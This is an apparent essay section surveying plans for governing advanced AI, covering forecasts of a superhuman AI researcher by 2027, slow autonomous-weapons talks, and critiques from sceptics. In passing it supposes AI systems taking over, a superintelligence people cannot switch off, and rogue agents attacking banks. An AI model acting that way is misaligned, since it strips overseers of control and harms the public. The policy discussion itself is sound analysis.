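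The more detailed plans mostly have less official backing. MIRI's draft treaty specifies how many chips a person may own, and MacAskill's plan for a joint project sets voting shares to the percentage point, but no government has adopted either. Trump and Xi have endorsed an agreement whose section on AI is a few sentences long. This is probably because a researcher can propose a voting share without consulting anyone, while a government has to persuade whoever would lose by it. Section 1535 is a partial exception because it is both detailed and legally binding, but it only requires a report. Amodei's law and the FRONTIER Act fall in between, with more detail than the Trump-Xi agreement and a better chance in Congress than a ban on superintelligence.

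The proposals also conflict. The joint project would allow training runs that MIRI's treaty forbids, and the security proposed for its data centres would weaken deterrence. A government therefore could not adopt every proposal in the table, and if it and its rival chose different ones, they would have no coordinated plan.

### The claim that nobody has a plan

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander writes that "nobody has a plan" for AI turning out to be as important as its makers expect. He says people do suggest regulating a little more, regulating a little less, or dealing with problems as they come up, but he thinks this won't be enough. Events may move too fast, and anyone who wants to regulate or react has to know what they are aiming for. He thinks people can't picture what it would look like for AI to go well.

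Kokotajlo told Alexander that Plan A was meant as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, retrain workers or weaken safety rules to keep up with China, voters could ask where the proposal leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. Alexander also borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in a crisis, when whoever has a plausible plan ready gets to shape it.

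Taken literally, Alexander's claim was false when he made it in July 2026. MIRI had published its draft treaty eight months earlier, and the deterrence strategy was more than a year old. He is closer to the truth about where the plans are meant to lead, since MIRI's draft ends with conditions for lifting the halt and the deterrence strategy covers the building of superintelligence in one sentence. He is also right about governments, as far as the public record shows.

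In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz makes the narrower claim that he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. He considers a plan bad if it assumes that the crucial events will come later than 2027, and equally bad if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback in case they don't.

Most of the plans fail one of the two tests. In Plan A the president makes the deal in 2029, which could be two years too late. The Pentagon's steering committee has the opposite problem, because its mandate expires at the end of 2027 even if AGI is still a decade away. Amodei's waiting period passes both tests, because it would work in any year and do little harm if no intelligence explosion followed. But two or three months of waiting would not make superintelligence safe, so it does not refute Mowshowitz's claim.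 Nobody has yet produced a plan that is ready for 2027 and also explains how to get through it.

### How soon it might happen

Mowshowitz was responding partly to a forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published the AI Futures Project's new dates on 10 November. They forecast two milestones:

- A **superhuman AI researcher** is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters expect this in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.
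- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is better than the best human experts at virtually every task. Their estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the first milestone soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is 2 to the power of 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. AI would be a useful assistant at the low end, but at the high end it would already be adding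 more to the pace of research than everything else combined.

The forecasters then estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much researchers say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
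| Extend the growth in AI's help to software research for each step in general capability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if AI can keep improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. If those are too high, most of the dates in the table are too early. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the overall conclusion. They also could not determine why their previous model had been so wrong. Its fastest version gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration METR reported.

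The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the group's December 2025 model put fully automated programming at May 2031 and superintelligence at July 2034, roughly four years later than before, after allowing for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his own estimate for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. A government that had planned around any one of these forecasts would have needed a new plan within months.

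Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. A government that accepted his estimate would have to prepare for automated AI research next year as something about as likely as not.

### Thirteen years of talks about killer robots

Those who say it is too late compare these dates with the speed of diplomacy. The nearest precedent is the attempt to regulate autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human approval. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) explains that the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to prevent negotiations on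 a binding treaty.

Most governments were willing to go further. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold its own meeting on the subject. Officials from 96 countries attended in May 2025, and more than 120 countries support negotiating a treaty. Guterres and the Red Cross wanted a binding agreement by 2026.

On the first day of the November 2026 talks on killer robots, Russia objected to the agenda, and the United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had asked for negotiations on actual rules. On the last morning, the diplomats announced a compromise to spend two years "elaborating" a possible accord, without deciding whether it would be binding (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). The Brazilian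 ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

Governments did not agree to draft a text on autonomous weapons until the thirteenth year of talks, and the text is due in 2028. If they began negotiating about AGI in 2027 and took equally long, they would have a draft in 2041, a year after superintelligence arrives in Plan A. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. On that schedule, even the one-year deadline that the Red Cross proposed for autonomous weapons would be too long.

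The comparison is a fair warning about treaties that need everyone's consent. But the talks lasted so long mainly because a few powerful countries did not want the result, and more time would not have changed their minds. Governments can move quickly when they want to. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and China agreed on an incident channel four months after Trump's visit. A deal between two countries also avoids the consensus rule, though one of these two, the United States, has spent years resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

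The forecast also assumes that nobody substantially slows development, though Lifland and colleagues recommend slowing it. They would like the whole industry to pause first and governments to negotiate an agreement afterwards, which reverses the order in their Plan A. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, because he thinks AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. If companies can pause for long enough, slow diplomacy matters much less. If the November forecast is right, it is probably too late to finish a worldwide treaty before AI can do AI research by itself, but there is still time for a law, an agreement between two governments, or a pause that a handful of companies start on their own.

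### What can wait for superintelligence

Planners have little time and should not spend it on problems that AI could solve later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) try to identify those problems.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" predicts that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and uses the past century to show how hard this would be to handle. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had taken a decade, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not have thought any faster, so the effect on them would have been the same as if technology had advanced at its normal speed but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

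One argument against preparing for any of this is that alignment is the only thing worth working on now. If superintelligence turns out to have aims of its own, it will take over and the other preparations will have been pointless. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems, such as the search for new drugs. If AI is about to become vastly better at finding them, a laboratory that hires more people to look by hand will gain only the few years before AI overtakes it.

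Other opportunities disappear before superintelligence can help. The clearest example is an agreement between the United States and China that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose the Americans think they have an 80% chance of winning the race and the Chinese think they have a 20% chance. A guaranteed 80/20 split would give each side the same amount it expects on average from racing. Both should still prefer the guarantee, because even a fifth of the total could make a country richer than it has ever been, while losing the race could leave it with nothing. But they would have to agree before either country wins, because the winner would no longer have a reason to sign.

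The example depends on the two governments agreeing about the odds. If each believed it had an 80% chance, their claims would add up to 160%, and no division would satisfy both unless they valued certainty very highly. The winner might also break its promise, as the United States did with Britain over atomic energy in 1946. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible is very hard, and suggest that AI might help. The United States already has about five times as much leading AI computing power as China, so American officials may feel sure of winning. This is a good reason to negotiate now, because every further sign of an American lead will make them less willing to share.

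By this standard, a plan can leave some of the five questions partly open. Governments could work out the details of a tax or a dividend later, with better advice than they have today, but they cannot postpone the promise to other countries, the choice of who may order a stop, or the means of checking. They also have to choose the trigger first. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose the moment when AI has automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Somebody would still have to measure that share, but this is a far more definite task than deciding whether AGI exists.

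### Slow hospitals and fast laboratories

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI would not be a single event, so a plan for the time after it would have no starting date. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, add that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They want researchers to look for ways to make testing faster and more efficient, work that gets little attention from either people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles or defenders of existing institutions.

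The three accept that advanced AI is transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to study it. They say that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They also think existing institutions need serious reform, which is hard to do without some idea of what is coming.

Their argument works well for hospitals, courts and schools, but less well for AI research, which happens inside a few companies that do not need a regulator's permission to try a new idea. A superhuman AI researcher could appear while most offices were still learning to use older software. If institutions change slowly, so do the ones that would have to respond, as the talks in Geneva showed. Slow adoption protects people from sudden unemployment but gives governments no extra time to decide whether to let AI design its successor.

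The disagreement is about whether AI can do research without people. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work, where it has not. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. METR instead measured how much faster a company progresses when people and AI work together, so both findings could be correct. Further tests of open-ended research would help show whether the trends in the forecast can continue, and the three plan to run them regularly.

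Mowshowitz agrees that nobody will be able to name the minute when AI self-improvement begins. He still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly started, with people less and less involved and each advance speeding up the next. A law can also set a threshold in a gradual change, as countries do when they choose a voting age without knowing the exact moment a child becomes an adult.

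### The charge of hype

Other critics object to the idea of AGI itself. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes AGI as a promise so grand and so distant that nobody can check it today, which keeps money and attention flowing for much longer than ordinary hype would. In his account, predictions of paradise and of extinction both make the people who run AI companies look like the natural guardians of the future, while politicians neglect nearer problems such as biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, traces the debate back to science fiction of the 1990s and calls it a scandal that this old dream still shapes discussion. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute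 even the two ideas that make up AGI, intelligence and generality.

Belsunces Gonçalves concedes that ordinary AI has produced tangible results, but his doubts about AGI have held up poorly. Since he called AGI almost entirely speculative, AI has proved famous conjectures in mathematics and begun to write most of the code at leading companies. Recent forecasts are also specific enough to check. The AI Futures Project will have been wrong if no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027.

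The claim that AGI crowds out nearer problems does not fit the UN, whose Scientific Panel gave AGI one sentence in its first report and whose Dialogue concentrated on poverty, human rights and children. It better fits Washington, where the race with China has become the usual argument against regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves is also right to ask who benefits when AI companies write the plans. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote two of the eleven plans in the table, and in both the company makes the first decisions. But this is a reason for governments and the public to write better plans, because if they decline to discuss AGI on the grounds that the word is hype, only the companies' plans will be available.

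### The danger of planning too early

A detailed plan can also do harm if it rests on a wrong picture of the future. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble electricity or the internet. They expect familiar problems in that case, such as inequality, and would rather reduce uncertainty first. For example, a rule that allowed only a few trusted companies to build advanced AI might greatly increase those companies' profits while doing little for safety.

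Early rules also tend to last. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major treaty on outer space has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. They take this as a reason to act early, because whoever writes the first rules may shape events for decades. A sceptic could take it as a reason to wait, because a mistake in the first rules could last just as long. There are many ways to make such a mistake with AI, as OpenAI and Microsoft found with their profit test for AGI.

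Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their picture is uncertain and describe it as the median outcome. They also accept that it would have been useful, at the start of the Industrial Revolution, to think about what an industrial world might look like and how to prepare for it. So their argument leaves room for planning, though they object to drastic measures that are hard to undo.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest reducing the risk by making a rule temporary, so that it lapses unless governments renew it, or conditional, so that it takes effect only if a stated event occurs. The joint project's first arrangements would expire by 2045, and Amodei's wait would apply only after a large rise in capability. A temporary rule may lapse just when people need it, and a conditional one depends on a well-chosen trigger. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, a conditional rule may never come into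 force, and the country that wrote it will have lost little more than drafting time.

### Resilience without a forecast

The last alternative is to make society better at absorbing shocks of any kind. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks, and Kapoor and colleagues now call it the most neglected defence. Players in RAND's crisis games asked for similar measures, such as backup systems.

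Resilience has practical advantages over all eleven plans in the table. It needs no trigger or date, and one country can begin without another's consent. A half-finished programme is still useful, whereas half of an inspection agreement may be useless. Resilience would also help in a disaster unrelated to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect far faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor, also recommend some general preparations. They would train civil servants in advance, let them use the best AI models, and develop AI tools that check claims and improve forecasts. They favour such measures partly because nobody can list all the problems that an intelligence explosion would bring.

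Kapoor and colleagues propose a broad set of defences that centres on resilience but includes alignment, so they do not claim that resilience is enough by itself. Resilience is best suited to damage that a society can survive and repair, such as a cyberattack on its hospitals or a sudden loss of jobs. Backup payment systems, for example, could keep a city fed while rogue agents attacked its banks. Resilience would do much less against a superintelligence that people could not switch off, or against a government that used an obedient AGI to stay in power for good. It also leaves out decisions that a plan should settle, such as whether a company's model may start work on a successor.
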